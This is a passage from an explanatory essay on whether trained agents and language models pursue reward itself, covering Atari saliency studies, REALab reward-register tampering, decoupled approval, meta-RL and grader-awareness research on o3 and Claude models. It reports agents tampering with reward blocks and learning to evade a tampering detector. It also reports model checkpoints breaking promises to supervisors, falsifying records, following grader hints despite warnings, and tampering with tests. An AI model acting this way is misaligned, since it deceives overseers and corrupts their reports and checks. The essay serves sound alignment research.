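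A memorised route doesn't help in a new level. Blacking out the scoreboard during training raised average reward on unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. This is good evidence that agents can learn to rely on a display to work out where they are, whether or not it shows reward.

A strict lookup table from score to move doesn't fully explain the Amidar results. If the agent used only the score to track its place in a memorised route, a fixed score would keep it at one point in the route and should have been at least as harmful as a random score. But the random and reset scores seem to have done more damage, so the agent probably combines the score with what it sees on the board. Sudden jumps in the score also create images unlike any in training, which might disrupt the network regardless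 of how it uses the score. An experimenter could check this by scrambling another patch of the screen equally often. The memorised route is a better explanation than disruption from unfamiliar images, but the experiment supports only the broader claim that the agent uses the score as information.

### What saliency maps can and cannot show

Saliency maps can identify a part of the screen that matters to a network's decisions. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), researchers added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that encoded the move an expert agent would make. They trained some networks to predict the expert's moves from screens with these hints, and others from screens with random values in the same pixels. The saliency maps clearly distinguished the networks that relied on the hints from those that did not.

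It is hard to tell what the network does with a region that a saliency map highlights. Atrey and colleagues surveyed 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behavior, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

In Enduro, a racing game in which the player must overtake a set number of cars each day, the agent's saliency shifted from the cars to the on-screen countdown as it neared the target. The researchers wrote that the agent "celebrates in advance". But they also observed that no reward arrives between reaching the target and the next day, and that the agent learns to stop playing during that time. The countdown shows when driving will stop bringing reward, so the agent could attend to it without valuing the number.

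Atrey and colleagues tested two popular kinds of explanation, and both did badly. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and can score quickly by opening a tunnel through the wall. A saliency map highlighted the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim there. But when the researchers mirrored the bricks or shifted them sideways, the saliency did not consistently follow the tunnel. Tosch and colleagues tested the behavior directly by giving a Breakout agent tunnels with one brick left to clear. The agent hit the ball to predictable places regardless of how the bricks were arranged.

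In Amidar, enemies near the player seemed more salient, as if the agent were watching for danger. But when the team moved enemies closer or farther away, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency was weak, with an absolute value of at most 0.063 when they measured saliency by covering objects and 0.132 when they blurred small regions. A salient score is therefore a reason to run an experiment on the score, but is only weak evidence by itself of what the agent values.

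### A reward model that reads the score

Designers can't always write down a formula for reward, so some train a reward model on examples or human judgments and use its output to train the policy. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) examined such models for Breakout and Seaquest, a game in which a submarine shoots sharks and rescues divers. Using recordings of an expert agent, they trained each model to predict the true reward from the latest four frames of the game. The reward was 1 when the agent scored and 0 otherwise.

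The team blurred one region of the picture at a time and measured how much the predicted reward changed. The position of the ball mattered most in Breakout, while the score display mattered most in Seaquest.

The reason is a difference in timing. Seaquest updates the displayed score in the same step as the reward, while Breakout updates it one step later. With invented scores, the model would see the following:

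| Game | Scores in the four frames when the reward arrives | Scores one step later |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 100, 100, 100, 120 | 100, 100, 120, 120 |
| Breakout | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5, 6 |

In Seaquest, a model can predict the reward perfectly by checking whether the score changed between the last two frames, even if it can't read digits. In Breakout, the score display updates one step after the reward, so this rule would give the reward too late. The model therefore has to learn about the game itself, by tracking whether the ball is about to hit a brick.

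When Michaud and colleagues removed the score from the picture, the Breakout model still gave the correct output at the right times. But the Seaquest model's output became much noisier, which confirms that it relied on the score.

The effect on policies is less clear. The team trained policies for 10 million steps with either the true reward or the learned reward, and evaluated them all on the true reward. It had always trained the reward models with the score visible.

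| Game | Return after training with the true reward | Return after training with the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746.0 | 712.0 |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934.0 | 540.0 |

Removing the score from Seaquest lowered the return of the policy trained with the learned reward by 24%. The policy trained with the true reward lost 47%, even though that reward did not depend on the displayed score. In Breakout, where the reward model ignored the score, the losses were 37% with the learned reward and 28% with the true one. The table therefore gives no evidence that the noisy Seaquest reward model harmed its policy beyond the effect of removing the score.

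The losses under the true reward suggest that the score gave the policy or the critic useful information. This conclusion is tentative because the figures have no margins of error and returns in Atari games can vary a lot between training runs.

Researchers working on reward models had already anticipated the problem seen in Seaquest. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which trained reward models on people's choices between short clips of play, covered the score with a black patch in all seven of its Atari games because a model could easily infer the reward from it. It also covered the speedometer in Enduro and the count of enemy ships in BeamRider. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) blacked out the score for the same reason.

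### Playing with the score hidden

If a policy uses the score only as information, an agent should be able to learn to play without it when the rest of the screen is informative enough. In Breakout, a second wall of bricks appears after the agent clears the first, and only the accumulated score distinguishes the two screens. *Graying the black box* (2016), as quoted by Atrey and colleagues, argued that the agent based its value estimates partly on the score's pixels, which might explain difficulties on the second wall. It proposed training an agent without those pixels. Michaud and colleagues trained a Breakout policy this way, and it earned less overall, but they did not report separate results for the second wall.

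The most extensive later test is in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Li, Zhang and Bareinboim hid parts of the screen in 12 Atari games, including the score in most of them, and trained agents on the recorded play of a demonstrator, an expert agent that could see the whole screen. In Pong, a table-tennis game, saliency maps suggested that the demonstrator constantly attended to the score and the opponent's paddle. An agent needs neither to win, because the opponent plays the same way whatever the score.

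The team's learning algorithm, Causal-DQN, makes pessimistic assumptions about moves the demonstrator did not choose. It averaged 21.0 points in Pong with both the score and the opponent hidden, slightly more than the demonstrator's 20.8. In Amidar, where the team hid only the score and the remaining lives, it averaged 282.6, compared with the demonstrator's 232.4. So an agent can play Amidar reasonably well without seeing the score. The filled segments on the board also show how far the agent has got, though a short number in a fixed place may be easier for a network to use.

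The Amidar result has limits. Causal-DQN reached only 462.8 with recordings from a second, much stronger demonstrator, which averaged 2,148.2. A standard agent that trained by itself on the masked game averaged 44.0, compared with 5.8 for random play. But it trained for only a million steps, and Li and colleagues found that such agents usually began to improve after three million. They did not report the same agent's results with the score visible, so the experiment doesn't measure how much hiding the score affects performance. The demonstrators could also see the score while recording, so the masked agents may have copied routes that the score had influenced.

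### Acting to change the score

None of these experiments found a policy that acts in order to change the displayed score, and they could hardly have done so. In an ordinary Atari game, the player can raise that score only by earning points, which also brings reward, so a policy aimed at a higher displayed score would play just like one aimed at reward or at shooting sharks. Falsifying the display shows whether the agent uses it, but the agent in Amidar had no way to correct the false score or raise it. The closest case is the agent that chased pictures of keys in its inventory, but those pictures showed keys, not reward.

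A policy trained with a reward model that relies on a display could learn to change the display. Michaud and colleagues describe how this might happen in a small grid, where an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal block in one of two corners and covers the block when it arrives. The reward model learned to output about 1 when no goal was visible and about 0 otherwise, which is correct in every training situation. The team confirmed this with hand-made images. When they deleted the goal, the model output nearly 1, although the agent had not reached anything.

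Policies trained on this model did almost as well as those trained on the true reward, both in the original grid and in another with goals in both corners. The team did not build a grid that also contained an object that erased every goal when touched. In that grid, the model would reward the agent for going to the object, even though the true reward there is zero. A policy trained on the Seaquest reward model would face a similar incentive if the game included a switch that made the score flicker.

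Adding such a switch to a game would test whether an agent values the display, but only if the agent could discover what the switch does. A frozen network with no memory cannot learn that a new object changes the score. Further training on the true reward would teach it to ignore the switch, since pressing it brings no reward. A better subject for the test is the kind of agent Cohen had in mind, which learns how to get reward in unfamiliar games by watching the score. If that agent found a switch that raised the score but brought no reward, and kept pressing it while ignoring the sharks, the display would be a plausible goal. The evidence would be stronger if the agent stopped pressing once the experimenter hid the score. Agents that can physically alter their own feedback make this kind of test possible.

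## Agents that can see or change their own reward

Most of the agents described so far could neither alter their reward signal nor see it. Researchers have lifted each restriction in separate experiments. Some built a world where an agent can push around the objects that hold its reward. Others gave the network each reward as an input and trained it on tasks it could solve only by using that input.

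### A reward held by two blocks

In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a simulated three-dimensional world with no secure channel for reward. A scoring program writes each reward into a register made of two movable blocks, a base block and an offset block, and the agent learns from whatever value the blocks then show:

reading = x_offset − x_base

The program writes a reward by placing the offset block at a distance equal to the reward from the base block's original position. Suppose the base block starts at 2. For a reward of 1, the program puts the offset block at 3, and the reading is 3 − 2 = 1. If the agent carries the offset block to 22, the reading rises to 20, but the next write puts the block back. If the agent carries the base block to −18, the next reward of 1 still puts the offset block at 3, and the reading becomes 3 − (−18) = 21. Every later reading will also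 be 20 too high.

The platform gives the agent a first-person camera view and the register's reading. In a task called Unlock Door, small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. Standing on a sensor opens the door. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, compared training methods on this task. They counted an episode as tampering if the reading ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. They measured task success by the true return, which the blocks cannot affect.

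| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| True reward, bypassing the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

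The agent trained on the true reward gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate roughly measures how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The agent trained on the reading tampered in 78% of episodes and collected almost no apples. Kumar and colleagues describe such an agent going straight to the blocks and carrying them to new places. Moving a block changes the reading far more than collecting an apple does, and the returns this agent observed were roughly 300 times as large as in the ordinary version of the task. The 78% figure is imprecise because the rate varied by 20% across three training runs, but a second task gave a similar result. In that task, the agent trained on the reading tampered in 68% of episodes and had a true return of 1.6, compared with 14.1 for the agent trained on the true reward.

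### Asking about an action the agent did not take

The last four agents in the table learned from approval, a score for how good an action is in the long run. Uesato and colleagues simulated the approver with a network that had already learned the task from the true reward, and this approver did not penalise tampering. Because approval already accounts for later consequences, the agent only has to choose the action with the highest immediate score, which amounts to setting γ to 0.

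Approval greatly reduced tampering. The agents mostly gathered apples and interfered with the blocks only when their route happened to pass them. An agent that considers only the next score has no reason to cross the room to reach a register. Some of the improvement in true return probably also comes from the approver, because it gives the agent much more guidance than an occasional apple does.

The decoupled versions remove the remaining incentive. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It performs one and asks for approval of the other, and training adjusts only the probability of the action it asked about.

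Suppose that taking an apple deserves a score of 1, and that shoving a block deserves 0 but adds 10 to the recorded score. With ordinary approval, the agent is scored on the action it takes, so the apple gets 1, the shove gets 10, and the agent learns to shove. With decoupled approval, the agent chooses the action it asks about independently of the action it takes. If it is equally likely to choose either action each time, half the questions about each action coincide with a shove. The apple's average score is then 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6, and the shove's is 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5. The tampering raises both averages by 5, so the apple stays ahead by 1.

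The general argument takes one line. If k is the action in question, δ(s, k) its true approval and c the amount the tampering adds, the average policy update is proportional to

E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇log π(k|s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k|s)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k|s)]

The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1. So the average update is the same as it would be without tampering. The proof requires tampering to add the same amount to the score whatever the agent asks about. It fails if an action can raise the score only for questions about itself. An assistant might do this by persuading its user that persuasion is good.

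Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate, needs a further correction. While the shove has the highest estimate, the agent both performs it and asks about it more often. Over training, the agent therefore tends to ask about the shove when readings are inflated, even though at each step it chooses the action to perform and the action to ask about independently. Uesato and colleagues compensate by making an update larger when the agent was unlikely to ask about that action. In a toy problem with two actions, the agent learned to strongly favour the right action in 98% of 100 runs with the correction and in 15% without it. With ordinary approval, it never did.

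The gains in Unlock Door were smaller. With the policy-gradient method, decoupling cut tampering from 18% to 6%, which matches the accident rate, but the true return hardly changed. With Q-learning, tampering remained at twice the accident rate.

The decoupled agents could have moved the blocks to get much higher readings, which their training program used. They largely left the blocks alone because the learning rule did not reinforce moving them. A high reading therefore shapes an agent's behavior only through the actions that the learning rule credits for it.

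### The reading or the blocks

The standard agents learned to pursue a correlate of reward, since the blocks convey the reward, and gave up nearly all the apples for it. But training had rewarded them for carrying blocks, just as it rewarded the CoinRun agent for reaching the end of the level. An agent that had learned "carry this block over there" would get the same readings as one that had learned "make the reading high".

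An experiment with a tampering detector suggests that agents can learn to tamper without being detected. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to recognise tampering, subtracted a penalty when it flagged possible tampering, and ended the episode when its estimated probability of tampering passed 0.5. The detector caught a standard agent in 98% of episodes. An agent trained against the detector eventually learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector.

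This shows that training can produce a new movement when the old one is no longer rewarded, but not that either trained agent had the reading as its goal. The second agent may just have learned a different habit over millions of steps. To tell a goal from a habit, experimenters would have to stop the learning and then change what the agent must do to get a high reading.

Uesato and colleagues report no such test. One way to run it would be to freeze the agent's weights and reverse the formula, so that the reading is x_base − x_offset. If the agent carried the offset block 300 units in the usual direction, the reading would fall to about −300. An agent that tracks the reading should then carry the block back, while one with a habit of moving blocks should leave it there. Kumar and colleagues also built registers that store a value in a block's orientation, so an experimenter could put two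 useless blocks next to a working register of this type.

A standard agent would probably fail to follow the reading in these tests, because the same movements always raised it in training and the agent never needed to watch it. If the useful movement varied between episodes, the agent would have to watch the reading to find out what worked. Training on varied tasks in this way is the basis of meta-reinforcement learning.

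### Learning from reward with frozen weights

In meta-reinforcement learning, a network learns how to learn. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) introduced closely related versions. In both, a recurrent network received its previous action and the resulting reward as inputs, and the training program used the same rewards to adjust the network's weights.

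This produces learning at two speeds. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the weights as the slow part, since they change only after several episodes on a task, and the network's memory as the fast part, since it changes at every step. After training, researchers freeze the weights, but the network can still improve on an unfamiliar task as rewards come in. The survey follows this line of work to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA), which adapts to new tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world within a few attempts.

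Two slot machines are enough to show how a frozen network can learn. Suppose one machine pays 1 with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25, and the better machine is on the left or the right at random in each episode. At first, the odds that it is on the left are 1 to 1. A win on the left is three times as likely if the left machine is the better one, so it raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. A second win raises them to 9 to 1, or 90%. A loss on the left then divides them by three, which brings them back to 75%. Results on the right machine count in the opposite direction:

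odds = 3ⁿ, where n = (left wins + right losses) − (left losses + right wins)

The network therefore only needs to keep a running count, n, in its memory. It pulls the left machine when n is positive, the right one when n is negative, and either when n is zero. With this rule, the network pulls the worse machine only about twice on average, so it earns about 74 over 100 pulls. A network that always pulled the better machine would earn 75 on average. The weights stay the same throughout, and reward affects later choices only by changing n.

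Wang and colleagues trained networks on several kinds of two-machine problem, including this one. In a harder version, each machine had its own payout probability, drawn at random between 0 and 1. After 20,000 training episodes of 100 pulls each, the researchers froze the weights and tested the networks on new machines. The best networks did better than two standard hand-designed algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, but worse than Gittins indices, a near-optimal method. Duan and colleagues got similar results with more machines. With ten machines and 100 pulls, their network earned 83.5 on average, compared with 82.8 for Gittins indices and 49.9 for random choice. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, it earned 438.9, compared with 463.7 for Gittins indices.

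### When a network has to use its reward

In the slot-machine example, a network that ignores its reward earns only 50 over 100 pulls, because nothing else indicates which machine is better. Duan and colleagues point out more generally that if different tasks require different strategies, the agent must act on its belief about which task it is facing, so it must use the information that distinguishes them. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing only the reward input, and performance fell to chance on all the slot-machine tasks.

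The argument depends on the tasks differing from one another. If the left machine were better in every training episode, a network that always pulled left would earn 75 without using its reward input, so training would not teach it to base its choice on that input. The argument also assumes that no easier clue is available. If a green light always marked the better machine, a network could learn to follow the light, and might keep following it if someone moved the light to the worse machine.

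Shah and colleagues found this kind of failure in an agent from *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), another team's study of whether an agent can learn by watching others. The agent moves through a three-dimensional landscape and must visit coloured spheres in a repeating order, which the game draws at random in each episode. It receives a reward of 1 for the first sphere it visits, then 1 for each correct sphere and −1 for each incorrect one. With five spheres, and both directions around the cycle counted as correct, a random guess at the order is right with probability 2/4!, or one in twelve.

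The agent has a memory and receives its own past reward as an input, so in principle it could find the order by trial and error. But its training episodes included an expert bot that walked the correct route, disappearing and reappearing at random. The agent learned to follow the bot and to repeat the route when the bot was gone. Following the bot brought no reward in itself, although a separate training objective taught the network to track the bot's position.

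### Following a partner into penalties

Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always went to an incorrect sphere next. The agent kept following it as the penalties accumulated, even though each penalty was available at its input, and scored far below a policy that moved at random. Following an anti-expert to ten spheres would earn 1 − 9 = −8, whereas doing nothing would earn 0. The agent still navigated well around obstacles, so its failure was not general.

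In the original study, a bot showed the agent an incorrect route for half an episode, and the agent kept repeating that route even after the bot was removed. In a later version of the study, *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) call this objective misgeneralisation and find it unsurprising, because the agent had trained only with near-perfect experts. They suggest training with a variety of partners, including unreliable ones and ones with other aims, which is the same idea as misplacing some of the coins in CoinRun.

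The same research shows that a similar agent can learn to do without its partner. The team measured dependence on the expert with the formula

CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E

where E is the expert's score and the A terms are the agent's scores with the expert present throughout, absent throughout, or present for the first half only. Suppose the expert scores 20. An agent that can only follow might score 20, 0 and 10, which gives a CT of 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. An agent that also remembers the route might score 20, 0 and 20, for a CT of 1. If the agent scores 20 in all three cases, its CT is 0.

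When the team trained an agent in a small, flat world with four spheres, CT rose to about 0.75 and then close to 1, as the agent learned to follow and then to remember. CT then fell back towards 0 while the score kept rising. The agent had learned to try different orders and keep the one that worked, which presumably involved reading its own reward, since the reward is what distinguishes a correct sphere from an incorrect one. In another run, the team enlarged the world as the agent improved. CT then stayed above 0.7, and the agent never began experimenting.

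The reward input was available in both runs, but only the agent in the small world learned to work out the order without the expert. In larger worlds, experimenting takes longer and a reliable expert reveals the order without mistakes, so an agent that copies the expert has little to gain from looking at its reward.

The anti-expert result is good evidence that an agent can see its reward without pursuing it. An agent that sought high numbers at its reward input would have left its partner, or at least stopped walking into spheres. It is less clear why the agent continued. The network may have registered the penalties without changing the agent's behavior, or it may never have learned what repeated penalties indicate when the agent is with a partner. The team found a unit in the network's memory that was active whenever the agent was inside a sphere, whatever reward it received there, but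 other units may have recorded the reward. Probing the network for the last reward while the agent follows an anti-expert would help distinguish these explanations.

### Using reward as information and valuing it

The slot-machine networks respond to their reward input, but the running count n suggests that they need not value it. A win on the left machine adds 1 to n because it is evidence about that machine. The network could use a coloured light that indicated wins in the same way, and we would not conclude that it valued the light.

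Like the agent in Cohen's magic-box thought experiment, such a network has to use its rewards to work out what to do. But in training, the reward it receives as input always equals the number used to adjust its weights, so a network that seeks high inputs will make the same choices as one that uses them to find the machine that really pays.

Removing the input, as Wang and colleagues did, shows that the network needs the information. Falsifying it seems a more promising test of what the network values, but the obvious version is inconclusive. Suppose the left machine is better, but the experimenter feeds the frozen network a 1 after every pull on the right. The count increasingly favours the right machine, and the network keeps choosing it, although its real earnings fall from 0.75 per pull to 0.25. An agent that wants the signal for its own sake would behave this way, but so would one that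 uses the signal only as evidence of its earnings. An investor with false account statements would likewise keep money in a bad fund without caring about the statements themselves.

The test needs a second sign of what the machines pay, besides the reward input. Suppose coins drop into a visible tray during training and always match the reward input. The experimenter then freezes the weights and makes the two disagree, so that the left-hand machine drops coins while the input shows 0, and the right-hand machine drops none while the input shows 1. A network that chose the right-hand machine would be relying more on the input than on the coins. But it might only have learned that the input is the more reliable sign, perhaps because a single number is easier to read than a picture of a tray.

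The last pull of an episode offers another way to test whether a network values the reward signal itself or only uses it as information. Seeing a reward is useful as information only if there is another choice to make, and after the last pull there is none. An experimenter could offer two machines with the same known payout, only one of which reports its reward to the network. A network that used its reward input purely as information would have no reason to prefer that machine. If it consistently gave up some real payout to see a 1 on the final pull, that would be evidence that it valued the signal, although a habit from earlier pulls, where seeing the result does help, could produce the same choice. Training on episodes of varying length, with the number of remaining pulls displayed, could remove that habit before the test.

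## Language models that pursue the task or the grader's approval

The agents that played mazes and Atari games received information about reward only through changes to their weights or, in a few designs, through a number in their input. A language model, by contrast, first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, which includes textbooks on reinforcement learning, marking schemes and arguments about AI systems that cheat. It can therefore represent rewards, graders and training runs before its own reinforcement learning begins.

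That later training works much like the coin robot's. The model gets a task, such as repairing a program, and usually writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. A grader, which may be a set of automatic tests or another language model with a list of criteria, then scores the result. Training makes the words that led to high scores more probable. The score goes to the training program rather than to the model, but a model trained on text about graders can guess that one exists and what it checks.

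A policy that does what the user asked can earn the same reward as one that works out what the grader will reward and does that. The two policies give identical answers as long as the grader rewards what the user wanted.

### Teaching a model what its grader likes

An experimenter can distinguish these policies by changing what the model believes about the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Marks and colleagues deliberately taught models what reward models prefer in a 2025 experiment, and that the models then behaved accordingly. A coin agent could not do this, since it can learn what earns reward only by earning it. The result shows that a language model can act on what it has read about a grader, but not how often ordinary training produces a model that does.

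Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research wanted to measure this tendency in models not built to display it. They call it reward-seeking and define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about the grader.

Their method trains a model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and transcripts that describe what the grader rewards. The documents never show an AI system responding to the grader, because the model could copy that response. The team avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. In one example, a model whose prompt stated the preference reasoned that it should side with the user because graders would reward that.

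An early version of the method failed because it changed the model's beliefs about only one authority at a time. The team had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which European law required list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python. The model inferred that the leadership must support the law and began using them.

The final version sets two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants a feature f and a rival, such as the user, wants the opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of answers with the feature, the gap between the copies is

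Δ = logit R(grader wants f) − logit R(rival wants f), where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R))

Suppose the grader's preference shifts the logit by g, the rival's shifts it by d, and the two effects add. The logit is then b + g − d for the first copy and b − g + d for the second, where b is the starting level, so the gap is Δ = 2(g − d). A positive gap means that the grader has more influence than the rival. A gap of zero means that their influence is equal, but it could be that neither has any or that both have a lot.

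### A promise to the supervisor

In one test of honesty, a model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, and must then either keep the promise or break it to finish a coding task. Højmark and colleagues compared an early and a late checkpoint, or saved copy, of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, both from a stage of training aimed at capabilities, before any safety training.

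| Checkpoint | Promise broken when the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Promise broken when the two preferences are reversed | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.21 |

The last column is derived from the percentages, each of which is based on about 300 runs. A fixed habit of finishing tasks no matter what would have kept the late checkpoint near 87% in both conditions. Its honesty depended heavily on which authority it believed wanted honesty, and the grader's wishes affected it more than those of the company's leaders. A second test, in which the model could falsify records to avoid penalties, showed the same pattern.

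Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke the promise about 87% of the time, close to its rate after reading that the grader rewarded finishing. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after reading either set of documents than before. The team suspects that reading so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent in general. That could have lowered all four figures, but it doesn't explain why the gap is so much larger for the late checkpoint.

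In one run, which the team chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated broken commitments as failures. It then reasoned that the grader ran tests, which would fail if the model stopped, so it should make the promise and break it.

### How the grader's influence grew

The same team also tested morally neutral preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. They trained 36 versions of each of four checkpoints from the o3 run, one for each combination of three style features, six pairs of authorities and both directions. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law.

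Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training against all three alternatives, while the gaps between the alternatives themselves changed comparatively little. This is the best evidence against the mundane explanation that later checkpoints were better at learning from documents, because that should have widened every gap. The growth was clear on short Python problems and in the promise test, but mixed on two of the other main tests. All these results come from a single training run.

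To test the method, the team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. The method identified the right authority in nearly every comparison. However, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The original model had already leaned that way, and this version had learned its role least well.

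Two further models came from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, which had rewarded them for passing tests on coding tasks without checking how they passed. Both learned to tamper with the tests. On short Python problems, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the version that cheated, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. The documents did not mention test tampering, so learning to cheat seems to have made the models more responsive to the grader's preferences in general. The smaller effect in Kimi K2.5 fits Redwood's impression that the training had affected this model less. An OpenAI grader's preferences may also have less influence on a Chinese model.

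These two models and the three made to please an authority are purpose-built. The o3 checkpoints come from a production run, so their changes, though smaller and less uniform, are better evidence about ordinary training.

### A hint that contradicts the instruction

*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a more direct conflict. The prompt contains an instruction to give one kind of number and a grading field with a hint that an odd number will earn the reward. Across several wordings of the instruction, the late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3. When the hint was written in a notoriously hard-to-read esoteric programming language, the late checkpoint decoded it by reasoning alone and acted on it.

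A model might follow such a hint because it interprets the hint as the real instruction. To rule this out, the experimenters added increasingly emphatic statements that using the hint would be misaligned. The late checkpoint still used the hint some of the time, including after a warning that people would review its reasoning in every such case. It often concluded that the warning was a bluff.

This test requires no extra training, but it has the problem that Højmark and colleagues wanted to avoid, because the model can detect that the prompt is about reward. The released o3's lower rate is therefore ambiguous. One of the researchers wrote in the comments that they expected o3 often declined the hint because it recognised an alignment test, but they had not yet checked this experimentally.

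### Written reasoning about grades

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya traced where such reasoning comes from. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the task's scenario. In alignment tests, the share of o3's answers that mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during capabilities training, although that training included no alignment tasks. Metagaming as a whole rose in both alignment and capabilities tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in a test where the reasoning stayed about the same length.

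Safety training had uneven effects on this reasoning:

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint → released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint → released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not given |
| Deliberate underperformance | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Falsifying records | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

Small maze agents also kept their earlier preferences through a second stage of training, but a language model's behavior is harder to interpret. The last row could mean that o3 learned to be honest, or that it learned to stop writing down its thoughts about grading, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which.

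A model can also reason about grades without changing what it does. In a test where the model could misreport its answers to a safety board, it reasoned increasingly about oversight during training, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that metagaming rose slightly during that model's training, though this varied by dataset. Another model judged the written reasoning, and OpenAI cautions that this judgement does not establish cause. In one security test, Astra's metagaming was mostly about whether the task was deliberately impossible, which a model can consider without caring about its score.

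### Unwritten awareness of the grader

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 looks for awareness of grading in the network's activations. The analysis used a different version of the model from the one released. Anthropic took the activations at 50 random points in each coding episode and passed them to a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into written descriptions. Another copy of Claude then judged whether the descriptions showed awareness of a grader.

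Most of this awareness never appeared in the model's text. Usually the descriptions mentioned only that a grader existed, but in some episodes they indicated that the model was considering how to satisfy it. Nearly all of those episodes came from model-graded tasks that Anthropic had already classed as at high risk of exploitation. On these tasks, awareness increased over training. The tool can produce false descriptions, so Anthropic checked its results against a simpler measure, how similar the model's activations were to those produced by sentences about being graded. The two measures broadly agreed.

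To test for a causal effect, Anthropic subtracted the direction associated with grader awareness from the activations, much as the maze researchers had subtracted the cheese vector. The model then did less of three things that Anthropic believes its graders encouraged: presenting minor decisions as judgement calls, drawing attention to its own good conduct, and saying it had followed instructions. The content of its solutions changed little, but its reward on these tasks fell, most of all when the subtracted direction was specifically about exploiting a model that acts as judge.

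This is the strongest causal evidence from ordinary training, but the behavior it explains is mostly superficial. When Anthropic rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the three habits became less common, but grader awareness fell only modestly. Other features of the training prompts must therefore also trigger the habits, which gives the evidence a competing explanation. Grader awareness was low in transcripts of real use inside the company.

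Awareness of a grader is different from an expectation of reward. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) used a probe to look for an expectation of reward. The final reward was 1 or 0. A probe trained directly on it could succeed by learning which questions are easy, so the researchers trained theirs to make each estimate of the reward agree with the next one as the model wrote its answer. If the estimate is 0.4 before a reasoning step and 0.9 after it, the probe has to detect a change in the activations at that step.

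The study found a small set of "value neurons" that encode how much reward the model can expect from its current position. This is a forecast, like the critic's estimate in a game agent, and not a preference. When the reward depends on a correct answer, these neurons could equally encode the probability that the answer is correct.

### A goal, a habit or a persona

These results have three competing explanations. The model may have a goal of getting high reward or approval. It may have a set of habits that passed tests in training. Or it may have taken on a persona, a character type familiar from text, such as a cheat who games every rule.

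| Explanation | When beliefs about the grader change | When nothing suggests a grader |
|---|---|---|
| Goal of high reward | Behavior follows the new belief | Behavior loses its target and is hard to predict |
| Habit of passing tests | Behavior stays the same | The habit continues if the prompt resembles training |
| Persona from text | Behavior changes only where the character's would | The character's faults appear in unrelated tasks |

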